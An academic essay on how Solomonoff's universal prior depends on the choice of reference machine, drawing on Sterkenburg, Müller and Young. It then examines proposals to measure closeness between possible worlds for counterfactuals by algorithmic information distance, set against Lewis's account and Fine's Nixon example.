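The critics' claim that picking a machine amounts to picking a prior can be made mathematically exact. A universal machine has a codeword for every machine it can imitate, and the codeword's length sets that machine's weight in the prior. Assigning a hypothesis the codeword 0, for example, gives it half of all the weight. One can also start from a list of weights and assign each hypothesis a codeword whose length gives it roughly the listed weight.

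The random-bits form and the mixture form yield exactly the same class of priors. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem. So a follower of Solomonoff who picks a machine that gives a hypothesis a one-bit codeword makes the same kind of choice as a subjective Bayesian who gives it a probability of one half.

One might hope that some weights are objectively better than others. Hutter argued in a 2005 book that $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the best choice, essentially because these weights are at least a fixed fraction of any other computable weights. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, shows that this can't single out a prior. Take any universal mixture, with weights $W(i)$ on a list of environments $\nu_i$. The list contains everything that a program can approximate from below, so somewhere on it, say at place $k$, is the mixture that has the weights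 Hutter recommends. Now divide the weight of that entry among its own ingredients. The new weights are

$$W'(i) = W(i) + W(k)\,2^{-K(i)} \quad \text{for } i \ne k, \qquad W'(k) = W(k)\,2^{-K(k)}.$$

The total probability of every string is unchanged, so this is the same prior. But its weights are now at least a fixed fraction of $2^{-K(i)}$, which is all Hutter's argument required. Since one can rewrite every universal mixture this way, Sterkenburg calls the supposed optimality meaningless.

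The same theorem is also a problem for the link with Occam's razor. In the random-bits form of the prior, short programs get more weight because the bits come from a fair coin. Suppose instead that the coin lands 1 with probability 0.9. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 0.12, while a program of two 0s has a probability of 0.01, so the longer program is about twelve times as likely. Yet Sterkenburg proves that, across all universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. So does almost any computable source of random bits, provided it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For any prior that the fair coin yields on one machine, there is another machine on which the biased coin yields the same prior, and on that machine shorter programs aren't always more likely.

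Sterkenburg says a universal prior predicts well because of its dominance. The convergence proofs rely on this property, which doesn't depend on how anyone writes the prior down. He doubts that Occam's razor adds anything.

The cap on a learner's extra loss depends on the weight the prior gives the true environment, so a defender can argue that simplicity still matters. But every prior gives large weights to some environments, and none can give large weights to all of them. If "simple" just means having a large weight, then every prior favours simplicity. To show that simplicity on ordinary machines helps, the defender would have to show that the environments we meet tend to have short programs on those machines, and no theorem about universal priors implies this.

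The problem extends to agents. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. He concludes that the formal measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest is "entirely subjective", because the scores depend so heavily on the prior.

### Letting the machines rank one another

If some machines are more natural than others, there may be a way to identify the natural ones without relying on taste. Müller tried to do this by looking at how easily machines imitate each other. His idea was that unnatural machines in general are hard to imitate. For example, $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because its program has to contain the whole of $s$.

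He turned this into a random walk over all universal machines. Start at any one of them and feed it a random bit. Having read the bit, it will treat the rest of its input in a particular way, which makes it in effect a new machine. If the new machine is universal, the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. (There is always at least one. A universal machine can imitate other universal machines, and the first bit of the code for doing so leads to a machine that can still imitate everything.)

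The walk goes straight from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U_{\text{nice}}$, because reading a 0 leaves a machine that can only print $s$. Going from $U_{\text{nice}}$ to $U_{\text{bad}}$ takes about a million particular bits in a row, so we would expect the walk to spend far more time at $U_{\text{nice}}$. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, whatever the starting point, these proportions would form a probability distribution over machines that nobody had to choose, called a stationary distribution. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these probabilities, would then give a prior that does not depend on any one machine.

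But Müller proved that there is no stationary distribution. His proof uses an endless chain of universal machines, $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into a fixed universal machine, which guarantees that $M_i$ is universal too. Otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of moving along the chain is $1/2$ at the first machine, $3/4$ at the second and $7/8$ at the third, so the chance of never leaving it is

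$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning. Since the walk can reach $M_1$ from every universal machine, probability keeps moving down the chain, and the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus, since each machine in the chain mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

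His second proof suggests that patching the walk to avoid chains like this won't help. Suppose we rename the outputs of every machine using any computable scheme that gives each string exactly one new name and never gives two strings the same name. If $C$ could imitate $D$ with a certain code, the renamed $C$ can imitate the renamed $D$ with the same code, so the network of imitation keeps the same structure. A ranking based only on that network must therefore give a machine and all its renamed versions the same probability. But each universal machine has infinitely many different renamed versions, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 or any other positive finite number.

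Flipping every bit after the tenth is a renaming of this kind, so the machine that favours ten zeros followed by ones ranks equally with the ordinary machine in any such ranking. At best, we could have used the walk to show that $U_{\text{bad}}$ is strange, which is the easier case.

Müller did find smaller collections of machines that have a stationary distribution. In one, all the machines share a reset word, a fixed string that makes any of them start again as one particular machine. With an 8-bit reset word, the walk has at least a 1 in 256 chance of returning to that machine within the next eight steps, wherever it is, so it keeps returning. But somebody has to choose the reset word and the machine. Every renamed version of a collection with a stationary distribution also has one, so no collection can be the uniquely natural one.

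He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity. To measure the complexity of a gas, for example, one has to write its state as a string. One person may list the positions of the particles first and another the velocities, and a computable renaming turns either list into the other. His theorems don't quite establish the general conclusion, since they concern methods that can't distinguish renamed machines. A method could use facts about what the strings stand for, but those facts would then determine the choice of machine, and people disagree about which of them belong in a prior.

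### Requiring short compilers

Rathmanner and Hutter assume that natural machines have short compilers for each other's programs. This suggests a simpler filter, which keeps only machines that can run each other's programs after reading a compiler of, say, 100 bits. The filter excludes $U_{\text{bad}}$ if $U_{\text{nice}}$ is already in the group, but it does not determine which group to start with.

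Suppose we have a family of familiar languages with short compilers between every pair, and we rename the outputs of all of them in the same way. By Müller's argument, every compiler still works and has the same length as before, so the renamed family passes the test equally well. If the renaming is complicated, the compilers between the two families may be enormous, and a rule that requires short compilers would then restrict us to one family without determining which. If we pick a machine first and then admit only those with short compilers to and from it, we have moved the choice to the first machine.

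The filter also admits some unwanted machines. An ordinary machine can imitate the machine that flips every bit after the tenth by running the program and flipping those bits of its output, which takes a line or two of code in most languages. A limit strict enough to exclude the bit-flipping machine would probably also exclude some pairs of ordinary programming languages.

### Averaging over machines

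Instead of choosing one machine, one could average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies priors of the form

$$P_{\mathcal{H}}(x) = \sum_i \mathcal{H}(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x),$$

where $P_{U_i}$ is the universal prior on machine $U_i$ and the hyperprior $\mathcal{H}$ gives every universal machine a positive weight. One might expect that the oddities of individual machines would cancel out and leave something more neutral than any single universal prior.

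Young proves that they need not. The averaged priors are exactly the same class as the ordinary ones. It is easy to see why every average is an ordinary universal prior, since a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. The other direction matters more here. Take any universal prior $\xi$, however strange, and any average $c$ over all the universal machines. The mixture $\xi$ contains everything that a program can approximate from below, so it contains $c$ with some positive weight. Take away a smaller amount $\delta$ of that weight and rescale what is left. The result, $\xi'$, is still a universal prior, and

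$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta c.$$

But $\xi'$ is one of the priors being averaged, and $c$ is an average of all of them. So $\xi$ is an average over all the universal machines, with most of the weight on one of them. Averaging therefore doesn't exclude any prior, even the one from $U_{\text{bad}}$. Young acknowledges that the result depends on the hyperprior just as the ordinary prior depends on the machine.

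Averaging over machines achieves little by itself. Suppose a hyperprior gives $U_{\text{bad}}$ a weight of one in a thousand. Since $U_{\text{bad}}$ gives $s$ a probability of over one half, the average gives $s$ a probability of more than 0.0005, compared with about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$. To bring the average near the lower figure, the weight on $U_{\text{bad}}$ would have to be about that small too. Choosing such a weight would mean already judging $U_{\text{bad}}$ to be absurdly complex, which is the judgement the averaging was supposed to replace.

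Young's main aim was to model learning from a collection of separate sequences, and the hyperprior does help with that. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well, so a learner can in effect acquire a better language from earlier problems. If the hyperprior gives the true source a weight of $2^{-300}$, the total extra loss over the collection is at most 300 bits, which over 3,000 sequences is an average of at most 0.1 bits each. But the relative weights of two machines change only if their predictions differ. If $V$ flips bits only after the billionth and no sequence in the collection is that long, $U$ and $V$ give every sequence the same probability, and their relative weights stay where the hyperprior put them.

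### Using a set of priors

One could also keep a set of priors instead of choosing one, and judge each action by its expected result under the least favourable prior in the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, uses this kind of worst-case choice. It was mainly a response to another problem, that the true environment may be too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set of possibilities that leaves some features of the environment open, and the agent prepares for the worst possibility in the set. An agent with many such hypotheses still needs a way to weight them, and if it does so by simplicity, it must again choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

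Suppose an agent applies worst-case choice directly to the reference machine. If its set contains every universal prior, then for any action, some prior in the set makes a bad outcome nearly certain, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. So someone has to limit the set, for example to priors on machines close to $U$. In the lamp example, the prior on $U$ favours a lamp that lights for both buttons by ten bits. If the compilers to and from each machine in the set add up to at most 6 bits, the advantage is at least 4 bits, and the probability that the right button works is at least 16/17, or 94%. At 12 bits, the guarantee falls to 20%. Real compilers are much longer than this, and at 50 bits the guarantee is less than one in a trillion, which leaves the agent with practically no opinion about the right button.

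### Whether the counterexamples are contrived

Defenders such as Rathmanner and Hutter reply that machines like $U_{\text{bad}}$ are absurdly biased. Müller agrees that $U_{\text{bad}}$ looks unnatural but adds that algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to say so.

We can object to $U_{\text{bad}}$ without a theory of naturalness. If we fix any universal machine, ordinary or strange, and then toss a coin a million times, the chance that the machine can shorten the result by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits. If a machine prints the result from a single bit, then someone almost certainly built it after seeing the tosses. Defenders can fairly insist that people choose their machine before they see the data, which rules out every counterexample that works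 by storing the data in the machine.

But it doesn't help against the machine that flips bits after the billionth. Someone could build that machine without seeing any data, and it stores only the position where the flipping starts. We call it contrived because we compare it with the languages we already use. A person brought up on that machine would call ours contrived, and the first billion observations would not show who was right.

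Most people will still feel that the ordinary machine is the right one, probably with good reason. People designed programming languages for this world, where regularities don't usually reverse at an arbitrary moment. But that is a belief about the world, which makes it an odd basis for a prior that is supposed to come before all such beliefs. Sterkenburg allows that there may be successful arguments for a most natural machine. He adds that the convergence theorems can't supply them, because those theorems support all universal priors equally, and that arguments for a particular machine look very much like arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

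## The view that closeness between worlds is algorithmic distance

Lewis ranked some kinds of similarity above others but never gave a formula for combining them. Michael Morreau objected in 2010 that nobody has any idea how to add similarities up or set them against differences. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek finds structural problems with both "the most" and "similar" in the phrase "the most similar worlds".

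In *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022) try to supply the missing formula for closeness between worlds. They propose that a possible world is close to ours if a short program can turn a description of either world into a description of the other. Their proposal relies on conditional complexity, not on a world's weight in a prior.

### Where the distance comes from

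The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) describes a case where this measure works badly. A black-and-white photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, so their Hamming distance is maximal, yet they look alike to us. Conditional complexity does better here because a very short program can turn one into the other by inverting every pixel.

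Conditional complexity can't serve as a distance by itself because it depends on the direction. A short program can erase any string, so the empty string is always easy to reach. But a program that starts from nothing and produces a long random string has to contain the whole of it. Bennett and colleagues therefore take the larger of the two values:

$$E(x,x') = \max\{K(x|x'),\, K(x'|x)\}.$$

Adding the two values would count some information twice. For example, given two unrelated random strings of $n$ bits, we can write a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. This record is $n$ bits long and, together with either string, determines the other. So a single program of about $n$ bits can convert each string into the other, although the sum of the two complexities is about $2n$. Bennett and colleagues prove that for any two strings, a program of length $E(x,x')$, plus a logarithmic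 term, converts each into the other.

They also prove that $E$ is universal among distances that meet two conditions. Let $D$ be any distance that some program can approximate from above and that doesn't put too many strings close to any one string (the sum of $2^{-D(x,y)}$ over all other strings $y$ must not exceed 1). Then $E(x,y)$ is at most $D(x,y)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. So two pictures that are close in any one respect that a program can detect are also close according to $E$.

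$E$ is an absolute measure, which causes trouble when the objects differ greatly in size. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, give the example of two related bacteria, *E. coli* with about 4.8 million base pairs and *H. influenzae* with about 1.9 million. Because of the difference in length, $E$ would place *H. influenzae* closer to an unrelated species of its own size. They correct for this by dividing by the larger of the two complexities:

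$$S(x,x') = \frac{E(x,x')}{\max\{K(x),\, K(x')\}}.$$

This is roughly 0 for identical strings and 1 for strings with nothing in common. Since no program can compute $K$, Li and colleagues used the sizes of compressed files instead. They built a family tree of mammals from mitochondrial DNA and a tree of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and both largely matched the accepted groupings. This is good evidence that the measure can detect shared ancestry in data, but it leaves open whether the measure can also rank the worlds that matter for a counterfactual.

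### From strings to possible worlds

Corrêa and de Oliveira adopt the formula for $S$, which Rathmanner and Hutter had also presented, to measure how much effort it takes to transform one object into another. To apply it to worlds, they assume that a finite string of bits can describe everything relevant. The description need only cover what affects the agent causally, so for a question about a local event it can leave out distant stars such as Alpha Centauri. The environment is again a Turing machine, with the laws of physics as its program and states of the world as its output.

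They illustrate $S$ with three counterfactual worlds, at stipulated distances of about 0.819, 0.548 and 0.150 from the actual one. They convert these distances into probabilities by calculating $e^{-S}$ for each world (0.441, 0.578 and 0.861) and dividing by the total. This gives 0.235, 0.308 and 0.458, so the closest world is the most probable. They hope such numbers can serve as priors where ordinary conditional probability is undefined, as when an agent asks about an action that had probability zero.

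But the choice of $e^{-S}$ largely determines these probabilities. Multiplying every distance by ten first keeps the order the same but changes the probabilities to about 0.001, 0.018 and 0.980. Corrêa and de Oliveira offer the exponential only as an example, and nothing in the theory of information distance fixes the scale. Their function also gives similar weights to very different worlds. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, a world almost identical to ours gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a world that has nothing in common with it. A thousand unrelated worlds would together outweigh the near-identical one by 368 to 1.

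Lewis's theory needs only an ordering of worlds, not probabilities. Corrêa and de Oliveira depart from it by taking a counterfactual to become less true as its world gets further from ours. This confuses how far-fetched the supposition is with whether the consequence would follow. "If the Sun had been twice as massive, it would have been brighter" has a remote antecedent, but that is no reason to doubt it. On Lewis's account, we would compare the heavy-Sun worlds only with one another. The proposal is stronger if we read $S$ as ranking only the worlds in which the antecedent holds.

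### Checking the laws

If a piece of butter had been heated to 150 degrees, it would have melted. But the butter is actually solid, so a world where it is hot and still solid may differ from ours in fewer details than one where it melts. To exclude such worlds, Corrêa and de Oliveira add a second function, which is supposed to test whether a world runs on the same laws as ours.

For a world-state $x$, they look for the simplest environment that would produce it. $SI(x)$ is that environment's weight, $2^{-K(w)}$. They then compare the two worlds by the ratio

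$$\Delta SI(x,x') = \frac{SI(x)}{SI(x')},$$

and write that this is approximately 0 if the same environment produced both. But then the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and the ratio is 1. Taking the logarithm would give the intended 0. Even so, two completely different sets of laws would also score 0 if their programs happened to be equally long. It would be better to measure the algorithmic distance between the environments themselves.

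The corrected formula still has a problem, because the shortest program that produces $x$ has to produce the accidents in $x$ as well as its regularities. Suppose the actual world contains a record of a hundred dice rolls, and in another world every roll was a six. Both worlds can obey the same laws, but the shortest program for the actual rolls is over 200 bits longer, so the function would count a difference in chance outcomes as a difference in laws.

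Algorithmic distance can also miss real differences in law. Corrêa and de Oliveira want to exclude a world just like ours except that the speaker is a wizard who can break the laws of physics at will. If the wizard never casts a spell, the description of that world's state may be identical to the description of ours, and a function that depends only on the description must then give both worlds the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to specify their laws separately.

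### Ana's lottery ticket

Corrêa and de Oliveira expect their method to be clearest where worlds differ by chance. In their Binary Lottery, a fair draw picks five numbers out of 256. Ana's ticket has 71, 43, 66, 87 and 99, and the draw produces 71, 43, 66, 87 and 100. They say the world where the last number was 99 and Ana won is exactly as far away as every other world that differs only in the last number. A random draw can't be compressed, so they see no basis for ranking one alternative above another.

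They count 252 such worlds and give each a probability of 1/252, which they write as 0.004% instead of about 0.4%. The 252 includes the actual draw, so there are only 251 alternatives. They support the equal probabilities with a calculation that gives each number on the ticket about 20%, but it doesn't measure a distance between worlds. They read each number's binary numeral as a decimal, so 71, which is 01000111 in binary, becomes 0.01000111, and they put that into $e^{-x}$. All five numerals start with 0, so the decimals are tiny and the results are all near 0.99.

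These slips are easy to fix, but the claim of equal distance is also wrong. $S$ depends on the programs that turn one draw into another, and some changes are easier to describe than others. Subtracting 1 from 100 gives 99, doubling it gives 200, and flipping the first bit of its eight-bit binary numeral gives 228. Changing it to 187 may require a program that spells out the new number, which takes about eight bits. If the machine has a short instruction for subtracting 1, the world where Ana wins could be among the closest. On a machine that makes it easier to flip single bits, 228 could be closer than 99, which differs from 100 in three bits.

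The mistake matters more when there are many chance events. Suppose a fair coin stayed in a drawer, and consider the worlds where someone took it out and tossed it a thousand times. For a typical sequence of results, the program that adds the tosses to our world must contain about a thousand bits. A program that adds a thousand heads needs perhaps a few dozen. Either way, a short program can remove the tosses. So on this view the closest worlds are those where the coin lands heads every time, or the results alternate or follow some other simple pattern, even though every sequence is equally probable.

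On this view, "If someone had tossed this coin a thousand times, the results would have followed a simple pattern" is true, which is absurd. The choice of machine won't prevent this, because worlds with patterned results are over 900 bits closer than worlds with typical ones, and switching between machines with compilers of 200 bits each way wouldn't close that gap.

### Stalnaker's and Lewis's assumptions

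Stalnaker assumed that each possible antecedent has a single closest world. He also accepted the limit assumption, which rules out an endless series of antecedent-worlds, each closer than the last. Lewis rejected both. Corrêa and de Oliveira agree with Lewis that several worlds can tie for closest, so a world where a coin lands heads may be as close as one where it lands tails. But they agree with Stalnaker that closeness has a limit, which they say is reached when worlds differ only in random details.

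The limit does follow from algorithmic distance, though for a simpler reason. Bennett and colleagues show that only finitely many strings lie within any given distance $E$ of a string, so a series of ever closer worlds must end. (Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for $S$.) But this hardly refutes Lewis, who was worried about quantities that vary continuously. He imagined a line slightly under an inch long and asked how long it would have been if it had been longer than an inch. For every length above an inch, another is closer to the actual length. Corrêa and de Oliveira replace worlds with finite strings, so such an endless series can't arise.

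Algorithmic distance also orders the remaining lengths strangely. Making the line 1.00000037 inches long requires a program that contains all those digits, whereas doubling its length takes very little code. So in the closest world where the line is longer than an inch, it may well be twice its actual length.

Program lengths are whole numbers, so many worlds should be tied at the same distance $E$. But worlds that are tied on one machine may not be tied on another. If the heads world and the tails world are both 40 bits away on $U$, they could be 40 and 41 bits away on $V$. Whether this coin is a counterexample to Stalnaker's uniqueness assumption would then depend on the reference machine.

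### Small changes and large compilers

Counterfactuals are mostly about small departures from what happened, where algorithmic distance is least reliable. Suppose a description of the actual world takes a billion bits and doesn't compress much. Pointing to one arbitrary bit takes about 30 bits, and in the code that Li and colleagues use for lists of changes, each additional flipped bit adds about 30 more. A world with one arbitrary change is therefore about 30 bits closer to the actual world than a world with two.

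An order is certain to survive a change of machine only if the gap exceeds the sum of the two compiler lengths. The gap here is 30 bits, so compilers of 25 bits each way are enough to put the order in doubt, and interpreters for ordinary programming languages are much longer than that. Dividing by the complexity of the world, about a billion bits, doesn't help, because it shrinks the gap to a difference of 0.00000003 in $S$. Li and colleagues prove that $S$ obeys the rules for a distance only up to an error of order $1/K$, where $K$ is the complexity of the objects. An error of a few dozen bits, divided by a billion, is as large as that difference.

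Algorithmic distance can also put worlds in the wrong order by a large gap. The photographic negative of our world is the world whose description has every bit flipped. A program that flips every bit specifies no location, so it can be shorter than a program that adds one scratch to one matchbox at an arbitrary place. For twenty scratches in arbitrary places, the difference would be hundreds of bits, so the negative would count as closer to our world than a world with twenty extra scratches.

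This result comes from the property that makes $E$ universal. Two things that are close in any detectable respect are also close under $E$, up to a constant. Li and colleagues say the measure accounts for the dominant feature two objects share. This is useful for finding related genomes, where we don't know in advance which resemblance matters. But for counterfactuals, we often need to ignore a resemblance, however striking. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) connects information distance with Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem. According to the theorem, if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct objects share the same number of properties, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Judging similarity therefore requires giving some properties more weight than others.

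A defender could accept that the machine matters and use it to represent context. Counterfactuals do seem to depend on context, as in Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used catapults or the atom bomb if he had commanded in the Korean War. Corrêa and de Oliveira deny that this is a case of context-dependence. They say that Quine left out some information, and that catapults are the better answer if Caesar commands in 40 BC and the bomb is better if he commands between 2006 and 2009. But two people can both mean the Korean War of the 1950s and still disagree, because they hold different facts about Caesar fixed. We could give each of them a machine on which the relevant change needs only a short program. But we would first have to know which worlds each speaker regards as close to choose the machine, so the program lengths would only reflect that judgement.

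### The button and the war

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to Lewis's theory in a 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. President Nixon never pressed the button that would launch a nuclear attack. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a nuclear war would make the world very different from ours. Jonathan Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* describes a version in which Nixon presses the button, a small fault in the wire stops the signal, he changes his mind, and there is no war. That world seems much more like ours, so if the most similar world determines what would have happened, pressing the button would have been harmless. Lewis replied by revising which similarities count, ranking violations of the laws of nature as the most important consideration.

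At first, algorithmic distance looks like a promising alternative reply. It measures how hard a difference is to describe, and a war that destroys every city may follow from one small change. Corrêa and de Oliveira don't discuss Fine's case, so the following comparison extends their proposal, using invented lengths.

We assume for now that the laws are deterministic and the machine can already run them. One program copies actual history up to the moment of decision, changes the button to "pressed", and runs the laws forward, which leads to war. A second program makes the same change but also breaks the wire, then copies the rest of actual history.

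| Step | War | Broken wire |
|---|---|---|
| Copy history up to the decision and find the button | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Change it to "pressed" | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Run the laws forward | 12 bits | |
| Break the wire | | 14 bits |
| Copy the rest of actual history | | 6 bits |
| Total | 72 bits | 80 bits |

If these are the shortest programs, and the programs that turn each world back into the actual one are not longer, the war world is closer by eight bits and Fine's counterfactual is true. But on another machine, running the laws might take eight more bits, and breaking the wire and copying might together take eight fewer. The totals would then be 80 bits for the war and 72 for the broken wire, making the counterfactual false. So whether pressing the button would have caused a nuclear war would depend on how concisely a programming language expresses "copy" and "run".

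The assumption that the machine can already run the laws also favours the war world. If the program has to state the laws, and this takes 400 bits, the war world is 472 bits away. The broken-wire world is still only 80 bits away, since copying doesn't require any laws. A defender could answer that the program can work out the laws from the history it receives, because conditional complexity ignores running time. But the program would then need a search routine, which might take a few dozen bits, and that is enough to put the war world farther away than the broken-wire world.

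With deterministic laws, a short program can recover actual history from the war world by undoing the press and running the laws forward. This stops working if later history depends on chance. Suppose that actual history after the decision contains a billion bits of chance outcomes and that the war world preserves no trace of them. Any program that turns the war world back into ours must then supply about a billion bits. The broken-wire world already contains those outcomes, because the program that produces it from ours copies them. Since $E$ takes the larger of the two directions, the war world is now about a billion bits away, compared with 80 for the broken-wire world. No compiler of ordinary length could reverse that order, so the broken-wire world is closer, which is the result Fine objected to.

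The defender can avoid this by using only $K(x'|x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the other world from ours. Neither Stalnaker nor Lewis needs closeness to be symmetric, since both measure from the world where the counterfactual is being evaluated. But Bennett and colleagues rejected this one-way measure because even a short program can erase a lot of information. A program could copy history up to the decision, switch the button to pressed, and leave everything afterwards blank. It would need little more than 60 bits, fewer than either program in the table, so "If Nixon had pressed the button, history would have stopped" would be true.

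I think the best reply is to put the laws first. Only worlds that obey the actual laws after the supposed change are then eligible, and program length ranks them. Corrêa and de Oliveira seem to intend something like this with their second function, although they don't say how to combine it with $S$. Putting the laws first excludes the blank world and any world where the signal vanishes for no reason. A wire can still break lawfully, for example because a contact was already corroded, but the program for that world can't go back to copying actual history. It has to run the laws forward, as the war program does, and also specify the corroded contact. With the lengths in the table, it takes 86 bits, compared with 72 for the war program.

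This gives the right answer for the right reason, since a broken wire is an extra change that nobody supposed. But the lead of 14 bits is still so small that most changes of reference machine would erase it. If the laws involve chance, the defender must also let them determine the probabilities of the outcomes, or worlds with simple patterns of outcomes will again count as closest. The laws now largely determine which world is closest, and program length measures only how much has to be changed before the laws determine the rest.

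## The view that closeness rests on laws and causal structure

Fine's objection assumes that the closest world is the one people would call most like ours. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, rejected that assumption. He started from counterfactuals that are clearly true and looked for a similarity relation that would make them true, whether or not it matched offhand judgments of similarity. He argued that it can't always match them. In the Nixon case, it seems true that the world would be very different if Nixon had pressed the button, and also that it would not be very different if he had pressed it and the signal had failed. If closeness were everyday resemblance, the signal would fail in the closest worlds where he presses the button, so the first claim would be false.

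### Small miracles and large ones

Lewis assumed deterministic laws and a launch system without faults. If two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and match exactly at one time, they match at all times. So a world where Nixon presses the button either differs from ours throughout the past or breaks one of our laws somewhere. Lewis called such a breach a miracle. He compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

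| World | Before the press | After the press | Miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Exactly like ours until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain | Events follow the laws, and there is a war | One small |
| Different past | Unlike ours all the way back | Events follow the laws | None |
| Failed signal | As in the war world | The signal vanishes, but fingerprints, memories and a tape recording remain | Two small |
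| Cover-up | As in the war world | The signal and every trace of the press vanish, and the world matches ours exactly from then on | One small, one very large |

He then ranked what counts towards similarity, starting with the most important:

1. avoiding large, widespread and varied violations of law;
2. making the region of exact match in particular facts as large as possible;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of law;
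4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which has little or no importance.

The war world is closest, so Fine's counterfactual is true. The war world shares our whole history up to the decision, so it has more exact match with our world than the different-past world has. The failed-signal world needs an extra small miracle, yet it matches ours exactly for no longer than the war world does, because one fingerprint on the button is enough to spoil the match. The cover-up world matches ours almost everywhere, but only through a very large miracle. The wire has to cool without warming its surroundings, the magnetised grains on the tape have to rearrange themselves, and the light that has already left the window has to lose its image of Nixon's finger.

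The same comparison explains why the future seems to depend on what we do now while the past does not. One small miracle can make a world diverge from ours, but making it match ours again would take a huge number of them.

Lewis also considered a simpler analysis that keeps the past fixed until shortly before the supposed event and then runs the laws forward. It gives the right answer about Nixon, but he objected that it can't handle suppositions without a date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and that it excludes time travel and similar exceptions by definition. A proposal that puts the laws first and ranks the remaining worlds by program length faces the same objections.

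Program length by itself badly misranks the cover-up world, placing it closer to the actual world than the world with the war. A program can copy actual history up to the decision, change the button to "pressed", and then resume copying actual history. With the invented lengths from the earlier table, that takes 50 + 10 + 6 = 66 bits, fewer than the 72 for the war. The program needs no separate instructions for the fingerprints or the tape, because copying restores them. A single short instruction can therefore describe a miracle that breaks the laws in countless places and many different ways, so program length misses the number and variety of violations that Lewis's ranking takes into account.

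### Which statements are laws

According to Lewis, the laws of nature are the generalisations that belong to whichever deductive system of truths about the world best balances simplicity and strength. A system with a few axioms is simple but may be weak because it leaves out most of the facts, while a complete catalogue of the facts is strong but very complicated. Hájek describes the corresponding theory of chance, which adds fit with the facts as a third standard.

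Program length could make this balance exact. For each system, we would add the number of bits needed to state it to the number needed to describe all the facts with its help, then choose the system with the smallest total. But the totals would depend on the language used.

Lewis discussed this danger in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). For any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" then implies the whole theory. If F counts as a basic term, this axiom is about as simple as possible, so simplicity can't help us choose between theories. Müller's machine $U_{\text{bad}}$, which prints a million random bits from a one-bit program, uses the same trick.

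Lewis's solution was to allow only predicates for natural properties, such as mass and charge, which make things really alike. He had applied a similar idea to worlds in 1979, when he wrote that both being grue does not make two gemstones more similar. Some ordinary respects also don't matter, such as the ratio of vowels to consonants when one compares the philosophies of Wittgenstein and Heidegger, but information distance can't leave them out.

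Natural properties therefore play the same role in Lewis's theory as the reference machine does in Solomonoff's, and a critic can ask who chooses either one. Lewis can answer that the world determines which properties are natural, and that physics may discover them. He can give this answer because his theory is about what makes counterfactuals true, but the answer doesn't help someone who wants a prior to use before doing any physics.

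Even a complete list of natural properties would not determine a reference machine. Two languages could have the same basic terms for mass and charge and still need different numbers of bits for "and", "if" or a loop. Lewis later hoped that nature is kind, so that one system is far ahead on any reasonable standard of simplicity. Its lead in program length would then have to exceed the sum of the compiler lengths. Our best physics plausibly has such a lead over a catalogue of unconnected facts, because the laws save an enormous number of bits, but a lead that large is much less plausible over the same physics with a switch at some distant date, which may need only a few dozen more bits.

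### Objections to similarity

Morreau's objection that similarities do not add up is based on a theorem about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into an overall ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single voter always gets their way. Morreau replaced the voters with respects of similarity.

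Lewis's four priorities escape the theorem by violating that condition. They work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If two worlds differ in large miracles, that difference alone decides which is closer. Letting one voter be a dictator is objectionable, but letting one respect of similarity override the others isn't obviously so.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use numbers instead of bare rankings, provided that the numbers for different respects share a unit. Corrêa and de Oliveira do this when they answer Morreau with a distance based on program length. Bits are the common unit, but the reference machine determines how the respects are weighted against each other, such as how many misplaced scratches are as bad as one broken wire.

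Hájek objects to Lewis's second priority. Suppose you did not click your fingers at any time last year. The later you had clicked them, the longer the world would have matched ours exactly, so Lewis's ranking implies that if you had clicked, you would have done so at the last possible moment on New Year's Eve. The same goes for everyone else who didn't click, so if all those billions of people had clicked, they would have done so in unison.

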